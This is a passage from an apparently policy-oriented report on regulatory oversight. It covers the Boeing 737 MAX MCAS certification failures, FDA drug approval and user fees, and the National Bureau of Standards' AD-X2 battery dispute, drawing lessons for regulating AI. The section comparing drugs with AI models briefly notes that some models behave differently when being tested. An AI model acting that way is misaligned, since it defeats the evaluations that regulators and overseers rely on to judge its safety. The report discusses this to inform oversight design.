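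The change took place in March 2016. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief engineer, approved it, although the House staff found that Teal did not fully understand the system. Boeing analysed the safety of Revision C of the software requirements, which contained only the high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing had reasoned that high speed was the critical case, so the assessment needed no update. It had also concluded that several false activations were no worse than one, because the crew would rebalance the aircraft after each.

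That reasoning depended on how quickly pilots react. Boeing assumed four seconds, in line with federal guidance. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so a pilot who responded in four seconds would stop it after about 1.1 degrees. A pilot who took ten seconds would face the full 2.5 degrees, since that movement takes just over nine seconds. In 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing had this warning about reaction times more than three years before it gave the software more power. No rule required Boeing to share the result, and the House staff found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.

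The probability figures were also open to challenge. Safety engineers rate a possible failure by its consequences, and the rating determines how rare the failure has to be. For an MCAS failure rated "hazardous", the target was one in ten million. Boeing's assessment assumed a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be flying in the relevant part of its operating range, so the chance of the fault itself could be as high as one in ten thousand and the two multiplied together would still meet the target. The review team objected that this was not standard industry practice. In its view, the guidance that supplied the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant to help engineers choose flight tests. An experienced reader could have raised the same objection before certification.

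On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air MAX left Bali for Jakarta with a refurbished sensor that a mechanic had just fitted. The sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use the switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer, which saved the aircraft. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. The next morning another crew flew the aircraft as flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings soon after takeoff. MCAS activated four times in six minutes, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after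 China, the European Union and Canada had.

### What the FAA's engineers did not know

The FAA at first had its own engineers review the safety documents on MCAS and later delegated the review to Boeing. Even before the delegation, its engineers lacked a clear view of the system. Boeing had written much of its paperwork by revising that of the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered among several documents. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design, and the important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal files. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that nobody could have learned from the submitted documents how MCAS was built, which signals it used or how far it could move the tail.

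FAA staff who took part in the flight tests had heard of the change, but the engineers responsible for certification had not, according to a DOT OIG (2020) timeline reported by Courthouse News. Within hours of approving the redesign in March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign and learned of it only after the Lion Air crash. The House staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. In February 2021, DOT OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concluded that the agency did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the Lion Air crash.

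Boeing's designees knew more about MCAS. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe it as an addition to the existing speed trim system. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact", and a designee agreed. In 2015 a designee asked whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS. In 2016 a designee raised concerns about repeated activations and faulty readings, the combination that later brought down both aircraft. Boeing did not properly address those concerns, and the designee did not take them to the FAA. Four designees also knew about the ten-second simulator result. The House staff concede that not all of this broke the rules.

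The people with the skill to find the fault worked for Boeing, which is probably the best single argument for requiring a regulator to keep that skill in-house. Under the older system, the designee who worried about faulty readings in 2016 would have reported to an FAA engineer and might have mentioned the concern.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review team believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would likely have led to a safer design. Nobody can test that, and the team worked with hindsight. But its members spent only two weeks going through Boeing's compliance documents, and they identified the missing analyses and the doubtful probability from files that existed before the crashes. An FAA engineer with the time and the access could have done the same.

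### Forty-five people and fifteen hundred

The FAA's Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office had 45 staff, while Boeing's ODA organisation had about 1,500. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers. Six of those engineers were senior, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that some of the other 18 might be at entry level. The office assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's five airliner programmes, and they had to examine the work that the FAA had kept for itself as well as audit the ODA organisation. The reviewers also noted that the FAA had very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, although a wrong assumption about human reactions was central to both accidents.

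The ratio is weaker evidence than it appears. An auditor doesn't need as many accountants as the company it audits, and a small group of very good engineers who could choose what to investigate might have been enough. The reviewers complained that the FAA's engineers lacked experience in some key technical aspects of the MAX and were too little involved to judge compliance. Money and hiring may not have been the only causes. In 2012 Congress had told the FAA to work with industry on problems in its certification process. An FAA manager and a Boeing employee from the company's ODA administration co-chaired the committee that advised the agency on this. After the committee reported, the FAA set out to improve and expand ODA, and a reorganisation in 2017 aimed, among other things, to make approvals faster and more predictable. A defender of the political view could fairly say that Congress and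 the industry helped to weaken the FAA's in-house skill.

### The case for delegation

The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not ask the FAA to take back the certification work it had delegated to Boeing. Its members treat delegation as an established practice worldwide that gives agencies expertise they lack on their own. They also hold that even very extensive delegation does not make flying less safe if the agency stays properly engaged. In Europe, private companies called notified bodies certify many products other than aircraft. Certifying a modern airliner takes about five years and produces an enormous number of documents, and the people who have just designed its systems understand them best. To replace Boeing's unit, the FAA would have to hire most of the engineers from the same industry.

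The safety record is the defenders' best evidence. From 2010 to 2018 American airlines had a single passenger death while flying more than 10 million flights a year. In May 2019, two months after the second crash, the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, cited the figure twice in a speech to foreign regulators. Although those years fall after ODA came fully into force, the record is mostly evidence for the system that came before, because airliners fly for decades and most of the fleet had received its certificates under the older arrangements. Boeing developed the 787 and the MAX under ODA, and the FAA had to ground both, the 787 in 2013 after its new lithium batteries caught fire. Two aircraft are a small sample, and the House staff accept that ODA does not explain everything that went wrong with either.

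The defenders also point to DOT OIG's finding that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. The committee's two senior Republicans made the same point when the inspector general's timeline came out, and blamed assumptions that now needed re-examining, according to Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020). Even the four-second reaction time matched federal guidance. Boeing said it had cooperated fully with the inspector general and made significant changes to its safety practices, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. The FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022) shows that the agency had already published a plan in May 2020 to address the findings of a committee that the Transportation Secretary appointed after the crashes.

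All this is a good defence of the people involved but a weak defence of the system. If an aircraft can meet every requirement and still contain a fault like this one, the people applying the requirements must be able to spot problems the requirements miss. The rules for derivative aircraft made this harder, because they let Boeing have the changed parts assessed without an analysis of how all the parts interact. DOT OIG also found that the FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in existing models. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports DOT OIG's conclusion that much work remained to fix weaknesses in the agency's certification guidance and processes. Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS new, partly because a version of it already flew on a military tanker, but the reviewers considered it plainly new because the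 MAX version did different things and worked differently.

### When skilled staff lose the argument

Some of the evidence suggests that skill was not the deciding factor, because the FAA had people who could check Boeing's claims but lacked managers who would act on their findings. In December 2018, between the two crashes, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. FAA managers also overruled specialists who objected to a change in the 787's lightning protection. In a draft internal survey from February 2020, 49 percent of respondents did not believe the agency would address safety concerns, and 34 percent named fear of retribution as one reason colleagues stayed silent.

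The House staff call this regulatory capture. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the overruled specialists are relevant evidence, and the emails show that Boeing intended to keep the FAA's scrutiny light. But dependence describes the MCAS story better than capture does. A company that controlled its regulator would not have needed to disguise a new system as an old one, and the FAA could not judge MCAS for itself without information that Boeing's employees had and did not volunteer.

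The case is also evidence that legal powers are not enough protection. The FAA could have demanded any document and withheld the certificate until it came. The House staff complain that the agency "did not ask enough questions", and an engineer who does not know that a system has changed has no reason to ask about it.

### What Congress and the FAA changed

Congress reversed parts of the 2005 rule when it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA must again approve the individual members of an ODA unit that works on large aircraft. It may not delegate findings on a critical system until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and the act makes it an offence for their managers to interfere with unit members.

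The early signs were mixed. The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020, after 20 months. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, who relied heavily on whistleblowers, alleged that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reaction times during the reapproval. If so, Boeing influenced a test of the same assumption that had failed. Two months after the act passed, the Transportation Department's inspector general still found the FAA short of engineering resources, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). The inspector general also doubted that the agency's oversight could reliably identify the next serious risk at Boeing. Peter DeFazio, chair of the House Transportation Committee, urged the FAA in a committee statement (2021) to carry out the new law without delay.

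In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening flew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in mid-air. Everyone survived. Investigators found that Boeing's workers had left out the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. The design was sound, so even the most skilled reader of safety assessments would not have caught the error, but an inspector in the factory might have. The FAA responded by limiting Boeing's production to 38 MAX aircraft a month.

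A month later, an expert panel required by the 2020 act reported on Boeing's ODA. It found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had left managers less room to interfere with its members, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through members' pay and the order of layoffs. The act had restored the FAA's say over who joined the unit, but Boeing still paid its members.

The FAA has also restricted Boeing's power to issue the airworthiness certificate that every aircraft needs in addition to its design's type certificate. This certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA took the task from Boeing's unit for the MAX in 2019, after the second crash, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production defects. Boeing kept its ODA for design work throughout. From September 2025 the company and the agency issued the certificates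 in alternate weeks. In July 2026 the FAA announced that the two had been reaching similar findings and returned the whole task to Boeing (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The change took effect on July 20 (Corry, 2026, *US FAA to allow Boeing self certify ALL of its B737 MAX*).

Taking turns was a sensible test of delegation, and a better one than the FAA had used before, because its inspectors did the same job as Boeing's and could compare results. But if the two sides inspected different aircraft in alternate weeks, similar findings show only that they recorded defects at similar rates. The comparison would not reveal a defect that both tend to miss. It also doesn't cover design approvals, the stage at which MCAS got through despite its flaws.

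Boeing has since regained much of its freedom. By the summer of 2026 the FAA had raised the monthly limit to 47. On October 20 it approved the MAX 10, the largest version of the aircraft, after what OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines* (2026) described as extensive safety reviews. Boeing (2026) says the programme included nearly 1,000 test flights and lists an enhanced angle-of-attack system among the new safety features. The FAA has kept some checks of its own. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that in late November Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from a new 737 assembly line and speed up production.

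Bryan Bedford, who heads the FAA, defended the return of the certificates by saying that government inspectors could now spend more time looking for defects earlier in the manufacturing process. That is a respectable use of delegation, and close to what the FAA promised in its 2005 rule. It depends on the FAA keeping enough inspectors who can recognize defects, and Congress decides each year how many the agency can pay.

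## The case that legal power and funding decide: drug approval at the FDA

Drug companies pay user fees that fund most of the people who review new medicines at the Food and Drug Administration. Congress authorises these fees for five years at a time, so the reviewers depend far less on the annual budget vote than FAA engineers do. The companies also cannot sell a new prescription drug in the United States until the reviewers are satisfied. People who think legal power and funding matter most see the FDA as their best case, because it has kept reaching its own verdicts for decades under presidents and congressional majorities of both parties.

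The FDA has more than the power to refuse a product. The FAA had that power too, and it approved the 737 MAX anyway. Unlike Boeing with MCAS, a drug company has to hand over the underlying evidence, gathered in a way the agency has accepted, and it cannot sell the drug if that evidence is missing.

### How the law makes companies produce the evidence

The FDA's control begins years before a company applies for approval. A company that wants to try a new drug on people must first send the agency its plan, and the FDA has 30 days to stop the trial by imposing a "clinical hold." Companies responded to clinical holds 239 times in fiscal 2025, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*. They also asked the agency 133 times that year to assess a trial's design before they spent money on it. Companies pay for the trials and hire the doctors who run them.

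When the trials are over, the company submits the results, including the records of individual patients. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. Its statisticians then rerun the company's analyses and try others, while its inspectors visit the factories and some of the clinics, where they compare patients' files with what the company submitted. For a drug with a new active ingredient, or a new biological product such as a vaccine, the review takes an average of 7,849 hours of staff time, nearly four years of one person's work.

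The FDA often refuses drugs at the first attempt. Of the applications filed in fiscal 2024, it initially turned down about a quarter of the priority ones and about a third of the standard ones. Of the standard applications filed in fiscal 2020, it approved only half the first time. When it refuses a drug, it lists the deficiencies, and the company can correct them and apply again. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complains in *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) that the agency refuses too many drugs that it later approves, often over problems at a factory. The complaint about delay is fair, but these refusals are also evidence that approval isn't a formality.

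The strongest argument for the legal view concerns incentives. Premarket approval makes missing evidence the company's problem, unlike in the battery case, where the laboratory had to deal with a missing pack. An ambiguous trial counts against the drug, and every month of argument costs the company a month of sales. The company, which knows the most about the drug, therefore has the strongest reason to disclose what it knows.

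One weakness of this argument is that agencies with the same legal power can use it differently. The European Medicines Agency also reviews drugs before sale, but for most of its history it has relied mainly on companies' own analyses and has not routinely reanalyzed the patient data. The law allows an agency to check companies' results, but the agency still has to hire statisticians to do it.

The other is that inspectors can find fraud without changing the outcome. In 2002 the FDA investigated a trial of Ketek, an antibiotic, that had enrolled about 24,000 patients. The doctor who had recruited the most patients had made up data, and later went to prison. David Ross, who had worked on the drug as an FDA reviewer, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007 that managers still presented the trial to an outside advisory committee without mentioning the problem. The FDA approved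 Ketek in 2004, partly on safety reports from countries where it was already on sale. In 2007, after cases of severe liver damage, the agency withdrew approval for two of the drug's three uses.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

In 1938, after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred people, Congress first required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. But an application took effect automatically if the FDA did not object within 60 days, so a drug could go on sale because its reviewer was too busy to assess it.

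In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that West Germans had been buying without a prescription for almost three years. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had joined the FDA the month before. She and two colleagues, a chemist and another pharmacologist, found too little evidence that the drug was safe. Kelsey repeatedly told Merrell that its application was incomplete, and each time the company sent more information, the 60-day review period started again. Merrell's representatives telephoned and visited her, and complained to her superiors.

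Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after taking thalidomide for months. She asked Merrell about it, and then asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, which the company did not have. In November 1961 a German paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, linked the drug to severe malformations in newborns, and its German maker took it off the market. Merrell withdrew its American application in March 1962. Around 10,000 children worldwide were born with injuries from thalidomide.

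Thalidomide still reached American patients because the 1938 law left companies almost free to give out unapproved drugs for research. Merrell had supplied it to more than a thousand doctors, who gave it to some 20,000 patients. The FDA later counted 17 American children affected by the drug, including some whose mothers had obtained it abroad.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying since 1959 to pass a bill on drug prices, with little progress. In July 1962 the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story on its front page, and in October President Kennedy signed a much changed version of the bill, which both chambers had passed unanimously. The new law, known as the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, ended automatic approval. It gave the FDA control over trials in people, required patients' consent, and obliged companies to prove that a drug works as well as that it is safe. The proof had to come from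 "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. The Supreme Court upheld the FDA's interpretation of that phrase in 1973.

The new standard also applied to drugs that the FDA had cleared since 1938. The agency reviewed more than 3,400 products with panels of outside experts from the National Academy of Sciences, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of them ineffective. Companies had been selling these drugs for years under a law that did not require proof that they worked, so the change in the law probably made more difference here than any change in the agency's staff.

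Kelsey's refusal fits the legal view less well. She succeeded under the weak law because she knew what a proper safety study looked like. As a graduate student she had worked on the poisoned medicine that led to the 1938 act, and in the 1940s she had studied how rabbit embryos handle drugs. People who think skill matters most can cite her case. But she still needed the legal power to refuse. Without it she could only have published her doubts, and Merrell had already shown little concern for them.

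### Power from reputation

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who with David Moss set the strict test for capture described earlier, argues that the FDA's reputation has been the main source of its power and also one of the main limits on it. His account fits none of the four explanations neatly. He distinguishes the power to give orders, the power to control access to the market, and the power to shape the ideas that everyone in the field uses, such as the numbered phases of a clinical trial. The FDA's influence over ideas extends well beyond its legal reach, since doctors, journals and foreign regulators all adopted the phases. According to Carpenter, this power took firm shape between 1961 and 1966, the years of thalidomide and the first rules on phased trials.

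The FDA's reputation depends on the audience. The public believe the agency "has kept them safe", Daniel Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010). Companies mostly believe that it will say no. The Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a sceptical review of Carpenter's book on the agency, retells a story from G. Kirk Raab, who later ran the biotechnology company Genentech. When Raab was selling drugs in the Amazon in the early 1960s, a Brazilian soldier would not let him cross an airstrip to his plane, and Raab argued until the soldier released the safety catch on his rifle. Raab told the story to explain what dealing with the FDA is like.

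The Reason Foundation reads this as a history of officials entrenching and extending their own power. *Drug Kingpin*, in Issues in Science and Technology, praises the scholarship but finds it less useful for explaining what motivates regulators. Neither objection addresses the point that matters for the legal view, that the 1962 law passed because Kelsey had just made the FDA popular. Legal power may well protect an agency, as it protects the Congressional Budget Office, but Congress gives that power to agencies it already has some reason to trust. The agency then has to keep that trust, because Congress will also object if it refuses too many drugs people want.

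### Why companies agreed to pay

By the late 1980s the FDA had the power to refuse approval but too few reviewers, and applications waited for years. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce puts the average review at more than 29 months in 1992 and says 70 percent of new medicines reached patients abroad first. *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, a KFF Health News summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, gives an average of 33 months in 1991. Drug companies and AIDS patients were furious, but Congress did not want to pay for more reviewers.

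Drug companies had long resisted paying fees because they expected Congress to cut the FDA's budget by the same amount. They accepted the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 because the fees would add to tax funding rather than replace it, and the agency would commit to deadlines in return. The FDA can still collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own contribution above a set level. The fee for an application with clinical data was $100,000 at first. For fiscal 2027 it is $4,600,753, slightly less than the year before, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. Companies also pay an annual fee for most approved products, now $416,857 each.

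The act expires every five years, and Congress has renewed it each time. The 1997 renewal shortened the target for a standard review to 10 months and left the target for priority drugs at six, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). The agency promises to decide 90 percent of applications on time. For novel drugs, it now counts from the end of a 60-day completeness check, so decisions are due about a year after submission for standard reviews and about eight months for priority ones. No law penalises the agency for missing a date, but it is under pressure to meet its targets because it has to show the companies at the next renewal what their fees paid for.

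Drug companies now pay for most of the FDA's prescription drug reviews. In fiscal 2025 the agency spent $1.76 billion on them, and company fees covered $1.36 billion of that, or 77 percent. The share was even higher in the Office of New Drugs, which employs most of the physicians who decide on applications. Fees paid for about 1,224 full-time posts there, and taxes for 88.

The FDA depends on industry for money, in the sense used here, but the dependence is weaker than it looks from the figures because no single company can exploit it. A company pays the application fee before the review, does not get it back if the FDA rejects the drug, and cannot take its application to a rival agency. The industry as a whole does have leverage every five years, when the fee program comes up for renewal.

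### Faster reviews and late discoveries

The fees worked as their supporters had promised. The FDA hired hundreds of reviewers and cleared its backlog of overdue applications by the mid-1990s. In 2002 the General Accounting Office reported that the median approval time for standard drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. Carpenter and three colleagues found in *Health Affairs* in 2003 that reviews got faster as the number of reviewers grew, and that it made no clear difference whether fees or taxes paid them. Congress could presumably have achieved the same speed with public money, but it chose not to.

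Critics had warned from the start that an agency that relied on companies' money would go easy on their drugs. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested a narrower suspicion, that the deadlines were doing harm. They collected approval times for every drug with a new active ingredient that the FDA had reviewed between 1950 and 2004, and found that after 1992 approvals began to cluster in the last weeks before the deadline. They then compared drugs approved in the final two months before their deadline with drugs approved at other times. The paper originally reported that the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the last-minute drugs, and the odds of a later black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high.

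Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate was very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8 for the first figure. A few months later, three FDA officials replied in the same journal that they could not reproduce the result from the agency's own records. Carpenter's group corrected errors in its data and stood by its conclusion. In 2012 Carpenter and other co-authors examined a larger set of outcomes, including safety alerts, and again found more problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

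The original odds ratios are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect, and the cause is also open to argument. Difficult drugs take longer to review, so if reviewers approve the easy ones early and keep reviewing the rest until the last week, the late approvals will include more dangerous drugs even if nobody rushes. It is much harder to dispute that the deadlines changed when officials decide and still affect that timing. In each of the five fiscal years to 2025, the median priority approval took exactly 8.0 months, the deadline for a novel drug.

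The act also got drugs to patients sooner. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2008 that this had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper bound for the years lost to drugs that companies later withdrew was about 56,000. The General Accounting Office had found only a small rise in withdrawals, from 3.1 percent of the drugs approved in the eight years before the act to 3.5 percent in the eight years after, though the difference varied a good deal with the choice of years. Unless the deadlines do far more damage than anyone has measured, the act has probably been good for patients, and the fees worth having. This evidence doesn't show whether companies should have a say in the terms.

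### The 2027 renewal

The FDA and the companies negotiate both the fees and the "performance goals" the agency must meet with that money, including deadlines, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Congress then votes on the agreement. The current act expires in September 2027, and the text of the next agreement is already public.

The FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page lists more than 50 sessions with industry between early November 2025 and early January 2026, in working groups on subjects such as finance, factories and drug safety. According to RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff, three trade associations took part in the negotiations. Over about the same period, the agency held three meetings with patients, consumer groups and others. Consumer advocates heard an overview of the proposed agreement in April 2026, when most of the bargaining was over. The FDA (2026) records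 that they raised concerns about public health outcomes and asked for independent researchers to have access to data.

The proposed commitments are mostly procedural. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) lists more meetings between companies and the agency about factory problems, and a single three-month extension when an inspection finds a problem the company can fix. An outside contractor would study why the FDA refuses applications at the first attempt, to reduce "avoidable" refusals. A separate proposal would halve the application fee for companies that include data from an early trial run in the United States, which is industrial policy and unrelated to whether a drug is safe.

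These terms influence what the FDA pays attention to, though none of them requires a reviewer to approve a drug. The industry helps choose the agency's performance goals, which are mostly about time. Speed is also easier to measure than a harm that nobody noticed. Because 77 percent of its review budget depends on the next agreement, the agency will watch the measures that agreement includes.

### Staff cuts since 2025

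Fees have not protected the FDA from government staff cuts. In March 2025 the health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs but said that it would spare drug reviewers and inspectors. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes mass departures in 2025 through layoffs and early retirement, and more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026. The commissioner, Marty Makary, had resigned, and his nominated successor was still awaiting Senate confirmation.

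The agency's own figures show that the damage was uneven. Staff time in the Office of New Drugs fell by less than 2 percent between fiscal 2024 and 2025. In the inspectorate's drug quality office, which is funded mostly by taxes, time spent on the fee programme fell by about 18 percent. The FDA had also promised the companies 352 new staff over five years, and it hired 100 of them in fiscal 2024 and 24 in fiscal 2025. So the fees seem to have shielded the reviewers, as the legal view predicts, but the people who check whether the paperwork matches what happens in the clinic or factory had less protection.

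FDA drug reviews had not clearly slowed by September 2025. The agency met all ten of its review targets for applications received in fiscal 2024. It was meeting eight of ten for fiscal 2025, and the two misses resulted from two late decisions. But 26 of that year's 30 standard applications for novel drugs were still pending, and the layoffs had happened only six months earlier. Bilodeau reports that companies are finding the agency harder to deal with. Any decline in review quality would take longer to appear, because people usually discover a drug's hidden dangers only after it has been on the market for years.

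The next user-fee agreement does little to rebuild the FDA. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, calls it the first in thirty years to be shorter, cheaper and lighter on hiring than the one before it. RAPS reported that Makary had suggested lower fees when the talks opened in July 2025. If Congress misses the September 2027 deadline, the FDA could keep paying its fee-funded staff for three to four months from the $414 million it had in reserve at the end of fiscal 2025. RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup* reports that the official said the Democrats' midterm victory is unlikely to affect the renewal. That expectation is reasonable, because the industry wants the act as much as the agency does.

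### What a drug has that an AI model lacks

Each tablet of an approved drug contains the same molecule in the same dose as the tablets in the trial, and the law keeps it that way by requiring the company to get permission for major changes to how it makes the drug. The FDA received 1,667 requests for such changes in fiscal 2025. An AI developer, by contrast, can alter a model after release, connect it to new tools or change its instructions, and the earlier test results may no longer apply.

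There is also a known method for testing drugs. British researchers published their randomised trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis in 1948, so when Congress required well-controlled investigations in 1962, it was making companies use a method scientists already knew. Nobody has an equally settled way to show that an AI model is safe, so a legal duty to prove it would leave the regulator to decide what counts as proof. Some models also behave differently when they are being tested, which a tablet does not.

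The FDA must approve a drug before it can be sold. Drug regulation also needed a check before human trials began, because Merrell's drug had reached 20,000 patients without being sold. An AI developer can likewise use a new model internally months before any customer sees it. A later section discusses whether governments should get earlier access to AI models by law or by consent.

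## The case that owning the measurements decides: NIST before frontier AI

NIST cannot halt a drug trial, ground an aircraft or keep a product off the market, but companies in at least one industry still send it their products for testing and advertise the results. People who think owning the measurements matters most cite this as evidence that a public laboratory with its own instruments, methods and secret test material can judge an industry it has no power to regulate.

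Such a laboratory produces its own evidence, so it needs only the product from the maker. Its staff take measurements every day, so they keep the practical skill that the FAA's engineers lost as their agency delegated more. It grants no licences, so companies have less reason to lobby it than Stigler's railroads had to lobby Texas. If buyers trust its figures, a poor result reduces a company's sales even if no official bans the product. Sinclair Weeks, the Secretary of Commerce, resented this power. In 1953, just after dismissing the director of the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988, he told senators that the bureau could "make the introduction of a new product on the market very difficult".

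### A packet of salts

The Bureau did little commercial testing. In 1952 it spent about 1 percent of its budget on testing goods, and only $25,000 on tests for agencies that police advertising and mail fraud. Its policy was to avoid naming brands, and a wartime mistake had shown why. NIST's official history chapter *Testing Can Be Troublesome* describes how staff tested a waterproofing paint called Aquella in 1942 and rated two of four walls "excellent" after one summer. By the following year they rated three of the walls "good" and one "poor". A New York City board still published the early report in full and approved the paint. When the Bureau's director wrote to correct a flattering magazine article, the Commerce Secretary retracted the director's letter.

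The Bureau knew far more about batteries than about paint. It had studied them since 1917 and built a small plant to make its own battery plates, and the head of its battery work had written the standard textbook. Since 1919 it had also tested powders and liquids that sellers said would revive a worn-out car battery, and it had never found one that helped. It published that finding in 1931 in a circular that named no products.

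Jess Ritchie, a former bulldozer operator from Oakland, California, wanted an exception for his powder, Battery AD-X2. He sold it as a remedy for sulfation, in which hard crystals build up on the plates of a battery left discharged and stop it from taking a charge. The Bureau's chemists found that the powder was almost entirely magnesium sulfate and sodium sulfate, the compounds in Epsom and Glauber's salts. But Ritchie had a respected chemist as his consultant and many letters from happy customers. According to Martin (2025), a historian of science, the Bureau explained the letters by noting that the instructions told users to clean the battery, top it up and charge it slowly, which would often revive it without any powder.

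The Bureau's staff treated some cells of a battery and left others alone to separate the two effects, and found no difference. Ritchie kept telling customers that the Bureau had never tested AD-X2, so in 1950 the Bureau broke its own rule and let the National Better Business Bureau, a business group that campaigned against false advertising, name the product. Ritchie had his distributors write to Congress, and 28 senators wrote to the Bureau in the second half of 1951.

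Allen Astin, who became director that autumn, tried to end the argument with a test based on Ritchie's own procedure. His staff numbered the batteries and treated half of them at random, and only Astin knew which half. A panel that included Ritchie's people then examined plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and could not tell them apart. Ritchie rejected the result. Shortly before the test, the two sides had discussed when to replace acid with water during charging. Astin believed they had agreed on a compromise, but nobody had written it down, and Ritchie called the change "ruinous".

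In December 1952 a Senate committee's staff announced that scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had confirmed Ritchie's claims, but the scientists had only measured some effects in very dilute acid and had drawn no conclusion about the product's value. The Bureau repeated the work and could reproduce only one of the eight effects, smaller bubbles during charging, which made no difference to a battery in a car.

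### Why Weeks dismissed Astin, and why he took him back

Weeks took office in January 1953, promising a better climate for business. He had been a director of a company that believed AD-X2 had saved it an expensive battery. On February 24 the Post Office, relying on the Bureau's tests, began returning Ritchie's mail marked "Fraudulent". Within days Weeks helped get the fraud order suspended. His assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, barred the Bureau from distributing anything on battery additives and recommended firing Astin, whom Weeks had never met. On March 24 Sheaffer asked Astin to resign. Weeks, who thought repeat customers were better evidence than laboratory tests, told the Senate's small business committee that the Bureau had not been objective enough because it discounted "the play of the market place".

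Scientists took the dismissal as an attack on all government research. The American Physical Society, the Federation of American Scientists and newspapers protested, and as many as 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to leave. Some of them were working on guided missiles, so the dispute now endangered a weapons programme. Weeks wanted the National Academy of Sciences to review the battery tests, but its president refused to organise one unless Astin stayed for the time being. On April 17, the day before the resignation was due to take effect, Weeks postponed it. In August he reinstated Astin permanently, and Sheaffer resigned a few weeks later.

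The Academy's committee reported in October. According to Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953), it called the Bureau's tests "excellent" and found the data adequate to support the view that AD-X2 was "without merit". In July 1953, Bureau staff had also put the powder into three of six cells in their building's power supply. After ten and a half years, the treated cells had on average 3.5 percent of the capacity of the untreated ones. Six cells are too few to prove much, but the result does not support Ritchie's claims.

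This case gives the measurement view mixed support. The Bureau chose its methods, obtained the product and refuted the maker's claims, but a minister could still withhold its findings. The Commerce Department's restriction on the Bureau's battery publications apparently never ended, and the cover of the National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953) carries a notice that only the department may release it. The findings also did not remove AD-X2 from sale. The Post Office cancelled its fraud order two months before the Academy reported, saying it could not prove that Ritchie meant to deceive. The Federal Trade Commission heard from so many satisfied users that it dropped its first case in 1956.

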